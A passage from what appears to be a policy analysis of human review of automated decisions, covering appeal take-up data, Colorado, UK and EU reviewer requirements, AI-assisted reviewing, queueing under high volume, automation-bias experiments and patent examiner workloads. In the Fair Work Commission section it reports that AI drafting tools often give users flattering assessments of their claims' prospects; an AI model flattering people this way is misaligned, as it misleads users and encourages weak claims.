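Charging for requests would reduce their number, but it would also deter people whose requests are justified. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, is free to consumers but now charges professional representatives £250 for each case after their first ten in a financial year. Complaints fell from 68,400 in the last quarter of 2024 to 47,300 in the last quarter of 2025, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026). The fee probably explains only part of the fall, because a wave of complaints about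 motor finance commission raised the numbers for some of that period.

### Take-up in Medicare Advantage

Some of the best public figures on how many people challenge a refusal come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning that they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. In 2024 they made 52.8 million of these decisions and refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and the insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered. These figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF.

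Take-up ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS. So even among insurers under the same scheme's appeal rules, an insurer could not have forecast its own rate from the average.

These figures may not carry over to automated decisions elsewhere. Insurers use AI in some prior authorisation reviews, but the published data do not separate automated refusals from human ones. Many patients also have a doctor who ordered the treatment and can argue for it. Rejected borrowers have no equivalent advocate, so a lender might expect a smaller share of them to request a review, other things being equal.

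KFF's newest analysis, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), gives an override rate of 67% for Medicare Advantage in 2025. This is not directly comparable with the previous year's 80.7%, because it covers only standard, non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers and KFF weighted it by enrolment. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so 2024 remains the latest year with a take-up rate. Override rates were lower in Medicaid managed care (47%) and the federally run insurance marketplace (43%). One possible reason is that Medicare Advantage insurers must send every refusal they uphold to an independent reviewer, which may encourage them to consider the first appeal more carefully.

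### Override rates and error rates

A patient with a strong case and a determined doctor is more likely to appeal than one who suspects that the insurer was right. An 80.7% override rate among appeals therefore does not show that insurers get four in five of all refusals wrong.

The share of all refusals that were wrong, *e*, is

*e = t × r + (1 − t) × u*

where *t* is the take-up rate, *r* is the share of appealed refusals that were wrong and *u* is the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. Suppose for the moment that every override corrected a mistake and every upheld refusal was right. Then *t* is 11.5%, *r* is 80.7%, and the first term comes to 9.3%. The second depends on *u*, which appeals cannot measure. If the insurers had made no mistakes among the unappealed refusals, 9.3% of all refusals would have been wrong. If they had made mistakes in a tenth of them, the total would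 be about 18%. If the unappealed refusals were as bad as the appealed ones, it would be 80.7%. To find out which is nearest, somebody would have to examine a sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

Overrides are also an imperfect measure of error. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document the insurer needed. In that case, the refusal may have been reasonable until the document arrived.

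Override rates vary too much between services for any single rate to serve as an estimate of the error rate. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of refusals and won 95% of those appeals. The inspector general inferred that insurers had refused some necessary care and was concerned about the people who had not appealed. According to a summary by the hospital engineering society ASHE, a companion report found override rates of only 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation.

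In traditional Medicare, the government-run scheme, people appealed 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment in 2022 and won 63.9% of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. This pattern would fit if only people with the best cases appeal when take-up is low. But nursing facilities have high take-up and an even higher override rate, so an organisation can't assume that extra requests will be weak.

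### AI-written appeals and complaints

The strongest evidence that AI tools are raising volumes comes from Australia. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,039 new cases in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as in all of the previous year, which was a record. The Commission's total workload has grown by more than 70% in three years. According to QLS Proctor's *FWC issues guidance note on AI use* (2026), the Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, sees nothing in the labour market that explains the rise and observes that it coincided with the spread of generative AI.

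Timing alone would be weak evidence, but the Commission also paid for research into how applicants use AI. The law firm Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026) reports that about 40% of those surveyed had used it, and that Commission members saw signs of it in 50% to 75% of cases in the six months to March 2026. The research also suggests how AI adds cases. People used to abandon applications because the forms were tedious, the law was confusing or the process was upsetting. Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) describes how AI tools lower these barriers, guide people through the procedure and assess their prospects. These assessments are often flattering, which encourages weak claims as well as good ones.

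If 40% of all applicants used AI, as in the survey, and none of those people would have applied without it, AI would have increased the number of cases from 60 to 100, a rise of 67%. That is a little less than the growth in workload. The true effect must be smaller, since many of these people would have applied anyway, unless the members' higher estimate of AI use is more accurate. Reforms since 2022 have also widened the Commission's jurisdiction, which could explain some of the growth, though *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?*, a briefing by the law firm HFW, notes that Hatcher attributes the growth in cases to older types such as unfair dismissal. The Commission is also handling several unusually large cases, which add to its workload whether or not more people apply.

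Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* reports that the Australian Financial Complaints Authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, and that the authority reports more use of AI. The New Zealand dispute service FSCL investigated 532 disputes in 2025/26, up 49%, but it puts economic hardship first among the causes and AI second.

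In the UK, AI seems to have made complaints longer but not yet more numerous. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated from a small sample that AI had contributed to as many as 35% of replies to its initial assessments. It has seen professional representatives answer a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages. Financial firms told it that they were also receiving long AI-written complaints, but that these had not yet significantly affected their operations. The service received 53,600 new cases between April and June 2026, only 600 more than in the previous quarter (*Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27*, 2026).

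Medicare Advantage shows no sign of an AI surge up to 2024, when take-up was slightly lower than in 2023.

AI has probably increased applications to the Fair Work Commission substantially, but its effect on requests to lenders, insurers and employers is still uncertain. A tribunal claim takes effort to write, so a drafting tool removes an obstacle. It would make less difference to a lender whose customers can request a review with one click. AI can add work whether or not it increases the number of requests. Hatcher told iTnews (*Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*) that AI-generated appeal notices raise multiple grounds, and the Commission has to address them all. He also considers it a gain for access to justice when a chatbot tells someone their rights and that they have 21 days to apply.

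### From 2,000 requests to 6,000

A lender that makes 40,000 adverse decisions a month would receive 2,000 review requests a month at 5% take-up and 6,000 at 15%. Both rates are within the range that KFF found among Medicare Advantage insurers, where the average of 11.5% would mean 4,600 requests a month for this lender.

The lender can forecast take-up better if it divides it into three steps. Some of the people it refuses notice that they can ask for a review, some of those want to challenge the decision, and some of those complete the request. The percentages below are assumptions chosen to show how changes at each step combine.

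| Situation | Notice the right | Want to challenge | Finish the request | Take-up rate | Requests a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague notice, no drafting help | 50% | 40% | 25% | 5% | 2,000 |
| Clearer notice only | 75% | 40% | 25% | 7.5% | 3,000 |
| Free drafting tool only | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 4,000 |
| Both | 75% | 40% | 50% | 15% | 6,000 |
| Both, and the notice persuades some people that the refusal was right | 75% | 30% | 50% | 11.25% | 4,500 |

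Each change looks modest by itself, but together they triple the number of requests because the steps multiply. The last row allows for the ICO's view that a clear explanation prevents needless requests. It assumes a quarter of requests are prevented, which still leaves more than twice as many as the lender started with. A drafting tool could also make people more confident, raising the share who want to challenge after noticing the right. If that share reached half, the lender would receive 7,500 requests a month, so 6,000 is not an upper limit.

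Past growth has been slower than this. Take-up in Medicare Advantage rose by about half in five years, and the same rise in the lender's rate would bring it about 3,100 requests a month. If requests grew as fast as the Fair Work Commission's workload, the lender would receive about 3,400 a month after three years. So 6,000 is a high estimate if the lender changes nothing, but it is reasonable to plan for if the lender is about to rewrite its notices or if a consumer group releases a free tool that reads a refusal letter and drafts the request.

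The lender can test a new notice on a few thousand refusals before sending it to everyone, but it can't control when somebody else releases a tool for drafting requests. It can get some warning by counting how many people open the review page, start a request and finish it, since a drafting tool should first raise the share who finish. If the lender had hired enough reviewers for 2,000 requests, it would have to find time for another 4,000 every month after the tool's release.

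## What the reviewer must do for a review to count

The hours the lender needs for those extra 4,000 requests depend on what a reviewer must do with each one. Broadly, a review counts if a trained person with the power to change the decision looks at the evidence again and reaches their own view. The UK's draft guidance and Colorado's rules set fairly specific duties for this, while the GDPR leaves most of the detail to guidelines.

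The Colorado rules are new and still unsettled. The Department of Law published a draft in August 2026 that covered human review in Rule 7.7, and a revision on 6 October that moved human review to Rule 8.7. It adopted rules on 19 November, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Anyone relying on either draft should check its details against the adopted text. Enforcement may also be delayed because the AI company xAI is challenging the act in federal court. If xAI asks the court to block the act, the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

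### From the objection to the reasons

Suppose the applicant in Leeds has sent the closing statement for the £2,900 debt that led to her refusal. The reviewer starts by reading what she sent. The ICO wants reviewers to consider any evidence the person provides, and Colorado's August draft requires them to consider the request and the person's individual circumstances. If the lender's software turns her message into a code such as "disagrees with decision" and files the attachment elsewhere before the reviewer opens the case, the reviewer will answer a general complaint she never made. The reviewer should also look beyond her objection, since someone who received a vague notice may well object to the wrong thing.

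The reviewer also needs the original evidence. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires reviewers to consider "relevant, available primary evidence". The act does not define the phrase, but it presumably means more than the score. The ICO wants reviewers to have all the relevant data and original facts that the system used. In this case the file that the system read still lists the debt, so a reviewer who consults nothing else will repeat the mistake. The reviewer has to compare the file with the closing statement, and perhaps contact the old creditor. Because the evidence has to be "available", it is unclear how far a Colorado reviewer must go to find documents the lender does not hold. The August draft does require reviewers to have enough training to recognise when more of the available evidence would be valuable.

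The reviewer then has to work out what kind of error the applicant alleges, because this determines which check could help her. Under the August draft, if the system seems to have malfunctioned, for example through a glitch or a wrong setting, the review may consist of fixing the system and running it again. If the system worked as designed but considered the wrong factors, lacked important information or met an unusual case, a person will probably have to weigh the evidence.

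In the Leeds case, if the credit file wrongly lists the woman's debt as open, the lender may only need to correct the file and rerun the system. But if the system is designed to count cleared debts against people for two years, a rerun would produce the same refusal, and a person would have to decide whether that is fair to her. A lender that treats every objection as a report of a malfunction will usually find that its system works as designed and refuse people again.

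UK law does not yet settle whether rerunning an automated system can count as human intervention. Shoosmiths ask whether a human must make the decision again, or whether it is enough to rerun the system with inputs a human has checked. Under the ICO's draft, human reviewers should assess "any reconsideration of the decision before it is applied", which seems to allow a rerun as long as somebody examines the result.

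The reassessment is the hardest step to verify. Colorado's act requires a reviewer who "does not default to the system output", and the 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities call for a thorough assessment of all the relevant data. But a reviewer who first sees a refusal and a low score may look for reasons to keep them, even when acting in good faith. Reviewers could instead write down a provisional view before they see the output. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) includes alternative wording that treats such a record as evidence of independent judgment. That wording concerns original decisions, but organisations could use the same method for reviews. It would work less well there because people rarely ask for a review of an approval, so the reviewer already knows that the system refused the applicant. The organisation can still hide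 the score and the system's reasons until the reviewer has read the file.

In Colorado the reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. A reviewer with that authority could offer the applicant £4,000 if her income does not support £6,000, which a reviewer with only "confirm" and "reverse" buttons cannot do. Formal authority can still be hard to use. If a confirmation takes one click and an override needs a credit manager's signature, a reviewer with forty cases waiting has a reason to confirm.

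The August draft treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, and the law firm Ogletree (2026) reads this as sufficient proof. A reversal is decent evidence that the reviewer had real authority in that case, but it is little evidence about how the same team reviewed the refusals it upheld. A careful reviewer may also rightly uphold most refusals.

Finally, the reviewer writes the reasons. Under the August draft, the reply must include the decision, the type of review, the factors considered and the reasons, which must be specific to the evidence and not just restate the system's general logic. The EU's Platform Work Directive similarly requires a precise and well-substantiated written reply. The usual failure is to send a template such as "We have reviewed your application and our decision has not changed." A proper reply might tell the applicant that the lender accepts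 she cleared the debt, but that her remaining repayments would take 48% of her income, above the lender's limit of 40%. She would then know that the reviewer read her statement and that a smaller loan might succeed. A reply like this takes longer to write, so an organisation short of reviewers will be tempted to use the template.

### Who may carry out the review

The 2018 EU guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and capability to change the decision. Later rules are more detailed, and the Colorado draft has the strictest requirements for the reviewer's independence.

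| Requirement | EU guidelines, 2018 | UK draft guidance, March 2026 | Colorado act and August draft | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Able to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter it | Able to approve, modify or override it | Oversight staff can override automated decisions |
| Competence | Appropriate capability | Training and qualifications to understand the system's outputs, limitations and risks | Training, and subject knowledge in proportion to the harm | Necessary competence and training |
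| Independence from the first decision-maker | No express rule | No express rule | Someone other than that person or a subordinate, whenever feasible | No express rule |
| Access to evidence | All relevant data and anything the person adds | All relevant data the system used and anything the person adds | Relevant, available primary evidence | No express rule |
| Freedom from retaliation | No express rule | No express rule | No steering by upper management, and protection from retaliation | Oversight staff have protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |

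A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the system. The lender's reviewer must be able to read a credit file and must also know where the scoring system tends to go wrong. The ICO's draft concentrates on the system, including bias and discrimination. Colorado's covers both and requires more subject knowledge when a mistake would do more harm, so a reviewer of lease refusals needs more of it than a reviewer of store card applications. A separate 2026 measure from the Colorado General Assembly is stricter for health insurance. It aims to prevent automated systems from refusing coverage without qualified human review and to preserve the central role of licensed clinicians. Relying on licensed clinicians makes competence easier to check, because licences are on record, but limits how quickly an insurer can find more reviewers.

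Shoosmiths argue that organisations must train reviewers and also assess the quality of their work. They cite the Dutch data protection authority's practical guidance on managing human review and a recent Austrian ruling on when a decision is solely automated. The Austrian court gave weight to training in independent assessment, routine scrutiny of results and discussion of outcomes with the people affected. Those controls applied to human involvement before the decision, but a review team could use all of them.

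Independence from the first decision-maker matters more in Colorado than in Europe. Under the GDPR, the right to review arises only if no human played a meaningful part in the decision, so there is usually no earlier human decision-maker for the reviewer to be independent of. A reviewer who works for the team that built the system may still be reluctant to find fault with it. In Colorado, people have often taken part. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an example from the October draft in which a manager interviews every candidate for promotion and reads their files. The rules still presume that the automated score influenced the result. A rejected candidate could therefore ask for a review, which someone other than the manager should carry out. The exception for cases where this isn't feasible helps a small landlord with no other staff, but the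 tenant may then get little more than a repeat of the first opinion.

Reviewers need protection because confirming a refusal is safer for them than overturning it. Nobody finds out whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, but if a reviewer grants a loan and the borrower defaults, the file shows who approved it. The Platform Work Directive protects oversight staff from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing their job, including overriding automated decisions. However, this protection is in Article 10, which covers general oversight. Article 11, which gives workers the right to a review, does not repeat it. A platform with separate teams for oversight and review could argue that its reviewers are not protected, unless national law makes clear that they are.

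Colorado's ban on steering is aimed at subtler pressure. A manager who tells reviewers that they overturn too many refusals has probably steered them, even if nobody loses a job. But it would be unreasonable to stop a manager from correcting a reviewer who has misread the lending policy. The October draft's rules on outside reviewers offer a way to distinguish steering from correction. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) explains that an outside firm may carry out reviews if the organisation stays accountable and the contract protects individual decisions from the organisation's influence. The organisation can supervise the firm's administration and performance, but not particular outcomes.

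If a lender's review requests have just tripled, an outside firm could help by supplying trained reviewers faster than the lender could hire them. But "performance" may include speed. A firm that earns a fixed fee per review has a reason to finish quickly, and a contract could set a target of ten minutes a case without mentioning outcomes.

Colorado's act requires a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The reviewer must also consider primary evidence, not default to the output, and have enough information to understand the system's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind the result. Businesses object that the state's department has gone beyond the act. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that the act requires only training and authority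 to override, which omits the other requirements.

The objection is stronger on independence and retaliation, which the definition does not mention. The department can reply that a reviewer who fears punishment has no real authority, so protection from retaliation only clarifies what the act already requires. Independence from the first decision-maker is harder to find in the act's wording. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wanted the department to strengthen its rules.

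### The lease and the store card

The August draft's examples of a refused lease and a refused store card require very different amounts of work. In the lease example, checking the system would achieve nothing, because the system lacks the result of the investigation that cleared the tenant of fault. The reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence and decide whether it changes the outcome.

The draft also considers a tenant who the system predicts is unlikely to pay the rent, even though the tenant's record is spotless and the data are all correct. The reviewer suspects a malfunction, so the appropriate review is an audit of the system. If the audit finds a fault, the company can correct the system and repeat the decision. If it can't correct the fault effectively, somebody has to assess the tenant's evidence from scratch. The example doesn't cover an audit that finds nothing wrong, but the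 tenant would surely need a person to look at the evidence in that case too.

It is doubtful whether this counts as a review under the act, which requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. A reviewer who confirms the refusal because the system worked comes close to defaulting to the output. The best defence is that when the store has a fixed threshold, the score is the only relevant evidence, and the reviewer has looked at it. If the shopper accepts the score, reading more evidence would not change the result.

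There is also a practical case for a quick check. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned during the Colorado rulemaking that giving routine matters the same treatment as hiring rejections would leave fewer resources for the people who most need a review. CCIA was arguing for fewer notices, but the point applies to reviews too. If the store answers 1,000 requests with five-minute checks instead of half-hour reviews, it saves more than 400 hours.

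What the shopper wrote should determine whether the quick check is enough, but the example leaves that out. If she only asked the store to make sure there had been no mistake, checking the system and the threshold seems proportionate. But if she wrote that the score reflected somebody else's debt, the system may have worked correctly on false information. Confirming the refusal without looking into the debt would be a token review, even if the reviewer tested the software carefully. She could use her separate right to correct the data, but the act does not require anyone to correct a score. She would have to get the debt record corrected, possibly by a credit agency, and then ask for a new decision.

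The quick check would also fall short of the ICO's draft, under which a reviewer should consider the data the system used and any evidence the person provides. A reasonable rule would allow a system check only when the person disputes no fact and raises no special circumstances. The organisation would have to read each request to find out, but a short message takes a minute or two to read.

### Software that helps the reviewer

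The August draft provided that automated decision-making technology "may not assist" in a human review. The October draft is more permissive. According to Mondaq's *The Statute Was The Threat. The Rule Is The Invoice* (2026), the technology may not perform the review, but other tools may assist if reviewers use them solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the act already excludes tools of this kind from its definition of automated decision-making technology. Reviewers still could not use a tool that recommends an outcome or scores the strength of an objection.

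The best argument for a strict ban is that the person has asked for a human judgment. If a second system recommends upholding the refusal and a reviewer signs the recommendation, perhaps no human has considered the case. The second system may also repeat the first one's mistake, since it is likely to reach the same conclusion if it reads the same faulty credit file. Accepting a finished draft is also easier than rejecting it, because a reviewer who rejects it must find the error and write new reasons. When time is short, convenience and automation bias both favour signing.

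Nevada has gone further than Colorado's draft would allow. In 2024 its employment department hired Google to provide a generative AI system for unemployment appeals. The system would use hearing transcripts and other evidence to draft a decision on whether the claimant should receive benefits, and a human referee would have to approve the draft before it went out. Officials expected the time to write a decision to fall from several hours to as little as five minutes in some cases.

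Five minutes is not long enough to check a draft against the record. An hour of speech is about 9,000 words, which would take 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A referee who conducted the hearing might remember it well enough to spot a serious error, especially soon afterwards. The lender's reviewer, by contrast, has not met the applicant and would have nothing to compare the draft with. But even a referee who saves this much time probably skips some of the thinking that people do while they write.

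Colorado's rules would not stop one of its own agencies from using a system like Nevada's. Mondaq reports that the department believes the act does not apply to state and local governments. A private insurer that used the same kind of system to recommend review outcomes would probably be in breach.

The case for allowing AI assistance is that reviewers spend much of their time on work that needs little judgment. Suppose a half-hour review includes fifteen minutes of collecting documents and writing the letter, and software cuts this to five. With 6,000 requests a month, the lender would save 1,000 hours, almost the work of eight reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews. Reviewers would still have fifteen minutes to consider each case. AI assistance would also help people waiting for an answer and applicants who write in a language the reviewer doesn't read. A good tool might also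 find evidence on page 40 of a bank statement that the applicant repaid the debt, which a tired reviewer could miss.

These benefits depend on the lender not cutting the other fifteen minutes. If it sees that reviews now take twenty minutes and sets a target of ten, the software will have led to worse reviews. A summary that omits the closing statement will also mislead the reviewer, even if it recommends nothing. The reviewer should therefore be able to open every original document from the summary, and should always read what the applicant wrote.

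When the software produces its draft matters more than whether the reviewer uses software. Software can help collect and translate documents before the reviewer has formed a view, but it should draft the letter only after the reviewer has recorded a decision and the main reasons for it. In Nevada's process the draft comes first, so a referee who disagrees has to argue against a result that is already written. Having the referee decide first would save less time, but the software would still do most of the typing.

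Colorado's line between presenting information and recommending a result is sensible, but it may rule out some useful tools. Suppose that after a reviewer has decided to uphold a refusal, a tool flags a document that seems to contradict the decision and prompts the reviewer to check again. The tool never recommends a refusal, so it could only help the applicant. The October draft would probably still not allow it, because the flag is an inference about the applicant's case.

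## How high volume turns review into approval

Suppose a proper review of a refused loan takes half an hour, and the lender has ten reviewers, each with 120 hours a month for this work. Together they have 1,200 hours, enough for 2,400 reviews. If they receive 2,000 requests a month, they have 200 hours left for difficult cases, training and sick leave.

If requests rise to 6,000 a month, as they might after a clearer notice and a free drafting tool, the reviews will take 3,000 hours a month. The lender could hire another 15 reviewers, but it would have to find and train them first. Until then, it can cut the average review to 12 minutes, or keep it at half an hour and add 3,600 cases to the backlog every month. With the backlog growing at that rate, anyone who asked for a review after about three weeks would wait more than a month.

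When volume is high, shortening reviews is more tempting than answering late, because applicants notice a late answer but can't tell how long a review took. A template letter looks the same whether the reviewer spent two minutes on the case or thirty.

### Why waits rise before the team is full

Problems start before requests reach 2,400 a month, because a team needs spare time to recover from busy periods. Suppose a news story about the lender's scoring system brings in 600 extra requests. The team can clear them only in the hours left over from ordinary requests, so the recovery time is the backlog divided by the spare capacity.

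| Ordinary requests a month | Share of capacity in use | Spare reviews a month | Time to clear 600 extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 83% | 400 | 6 weeks |
| 2,200 | 92% | 200 | 3 months |
| 2,300 | 96% | 100 | 6 months |
| 2,350 | 98% | 50 | 12 months |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0 | Never |

When ordinary requests rise from 2,000 to 2,350, the workload grows by less than a fifth, but recovery takes eight times as long. If a similar news story brought in 600 extra requests every four months, the team with 2,350 ordinary requests would clear only 200 of them before the next batch arrived, and its backlog would grow each time.

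Ordinary randomness has the same effect on a smaller scale. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer handles requests that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. The average wait before a review starts is *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) times the average length of a review, where *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews average half an hour, the average wait is two working hours when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, nine and a half at 95% and nearly fifty at 99%. Waits are shorter when ten reviewers share one queue, since the next case goes to whoever is free, but they still climb steeply as the reviewers near full capacity.

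The 200 spare hours in the first row let the team clear backlogs and cover absences. If the lender let one reviewer go, the other nine could still complete 2,160 reviews a month, more than the 2,000 that normally arrive. But clearing the 600 extra requests would then take almost four months instead of six weeks, and if one of the nine had a long illness, the team could not keep up with its ordinary workload.

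### The fastest way to close a case

A reviewer under pressure can save the most time by confirming the system's decision, since only an override requires new reasons. An average of 12 minutes per request can therefore hide very unequal treatment. Suppose a token review takes two minutes. With 1,200 hours, the team could spend 30 minutes on each of 2,143 of the 6,000 requests and confirm the other 3,857 in two minutes each. The monthly figures would show 6,000 answers, all on time, at an average of 12 minutes.

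If a full review would overturn one refusal in five, 1,200 of the 6,000 applicants ought to succeed. A team that chose cases for full review at random would overturn about 429 refusals, and the other 771 people would lose even though a full review would have overturned their refusals too. The team could do better by picking the requests that look strongest, but this would favour applicants who write well or use a good drafting tool.

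The override rate would fall from 20% to about 7%. A manager who didn't know how the reviewers had spent their time might take the drop as good news about the scoring system.

### Experiments on automation bias and time pressure

The calculation assumes that hurried reviewers side with the system. Experiments give some support for this, though less than one might expect.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a working model that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so participants saw realistic mistakes.

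On average, the AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. To measure automation bias, the researchers checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, a participant who had been on the correct side without the AI moved to the wrong side when the AI's estimate was also wrong. In 29 cases, a correct AI estimate moved a participant from the wrong side to the correct one.

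Harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates each. But the errors in those cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4 without it. Participants' average reliance on the AI also rose with the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it. A statistical model gave a similar result. With the countdown, the weight of a participant's own earlier estimate in the final answer fell from 0.57 to 0.50, while the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

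For a reviewer who can only uphold or overturn a refusal, the number of harmful changes matters more than their size, and that number stayed the same. However, with 280 estimates in each condition, the experiment was too small to reliably detect a rise from 7% to 10%. The 7% is also a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among the AI's mistakes must be higher. But some participants may have crossed the threshold by chance, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how many.

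Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases, not because of a countdown. The pressure from a backlog can last for months, rather than the ten seconds allowed for an image. The participants had also judged every image without AI help before they saw the AI's answer, whereas a lender's reviewer normally sees the refusal before assessing the application.

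The same paper summarises earlier research on time pressure, which has mixed results. In some experiments, people relied more on automation when they were short of time, while in others they relied on it less. In a study of AI-assisted predictions of students' performance, people with less time stayed closer to the AI's figure. The evidence that wrong advice does damage is more consistent. A meta-analysis of medical studies found that wrong advice from a system increased the risk of an incorrect clinical judgment by 26%.

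In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants relied less on the AI. Each step up in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a drop of 0.06 in reliance, about as much as the countdown added. A lender that hires beginners to clear a backlog may therefore finish its reviews sooner, but with reviewers who agree with the system more than the old staff did.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

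The best evidence about real workloads comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners spend an average of 19 hours deciding whether an invention deserves a patent. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual examiners through successive promotions. The office expects senior examiners to work faster, so each promotion reduces the hours they may spend on an application. Wasserman's *Responses to Questions for the Record*, written for the US Senate, put the reduction at roughly 10% to 15%, so three promotions would cut the time by between 27% and 39%.

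After these promotions, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The extra patents were of below-average quality, which suggests that the examiners would have rejected some of them with more time to search for problems. The research drew on 1.4 million applications, according to IPWatchdog's sceptical account, *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). The grant rate in the top grade was 29% higher than in the lowest grade studied. The researchers estimated that doubling examination time would reduce the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

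Promoted examiners are also more experienced and may recognise a good application sooner, but that alone would not explain why the additional patents were worse than average. Frakes and Wasserman also compared grant rates by years of experience within the same grade, which helps to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Other changes that come with seniority, such as lighter supervision, are harder to rule out, so some of the increase in grants may not be due to shorter review time.

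Having less time led patent examiners to grant more applications, but it would probably lead a lender's reviewers to uphold more refusals. US law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner who runs out of time to find a reason to reject it grants it. In most reviews of automated decisions, the refusal stands unless the reviewer finds a reason to change it. In both cases, the hurried official accepts whichever outcome needs the least justification. A lender could weaken this effect by requiring reviewers to write fuller reasons for upholding a refusal than for overturning it.

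The size of the effect in the patent study does not apply to human review of automated decisions. Patent examiners had no automated recommendation to follow, and they lost a modest part of a long examination. A reviewer whose time fell from 30 minutes to 12 would lose 60% of a short review. But the study shows that trained professionals, doing their normal jobs over many years, decide differently when their employer gives them less time. This makes up for the main weakness of the pathology experiment.

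### The candidates nobody reads

Volume can also change which cases get attention. When the ICO examined automated recruitment for a 2026 report, most employers told it that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went through. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Employers also could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

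The ICO illustrates this with a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager using it is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and rejects the red ones after a glance. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

Reading 400 applications at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours, so a manager may read only the 60 that the tool marked green, which takes ten. Even a careful reading of those 60 won't reveal the strong candidates the tool scored low. These are the tool's most harmful mistakes because nobody reads those applications or has reason to suspect an error, whereas a weak candidate with a high score will probably fail at interview.

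These managers helped make the original decision rather than reviewing it afterwards. A reviewer with too many requests could sort them the same way, by reading the borderline scores carefully and confirming the low ones.

Employers' own accounts are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% said they had no oversight. That research covered every use of AI, including many that involve no decision about a person, so it does not directly contradict the recruitment findings. But the recruiters also believed a human was making the decisions. In another survey the ICO cites, 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

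Official statistics may undercount automated decisions if businesses wrongly believe that their staff meaningfully review them. Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO says many others class their systems as decision support, and infers that fully automated decisions are uncommon because a human remains involved. Its own report on recruitment gives reason to doubt some of those classifications. However, the report does not give the share of employers that misclassified their systems, so it does not yet provide a way to correct the 1% figure.

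### 300,000 refusals in 100 hours

The health insurer Cigna is an example of how cursory sign-off can become when an organisation builds a process around speed. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published internal records about a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The system compared claims with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim did not match the list, the system marked it for refusal and sent it to a Cigna doctor to sign.

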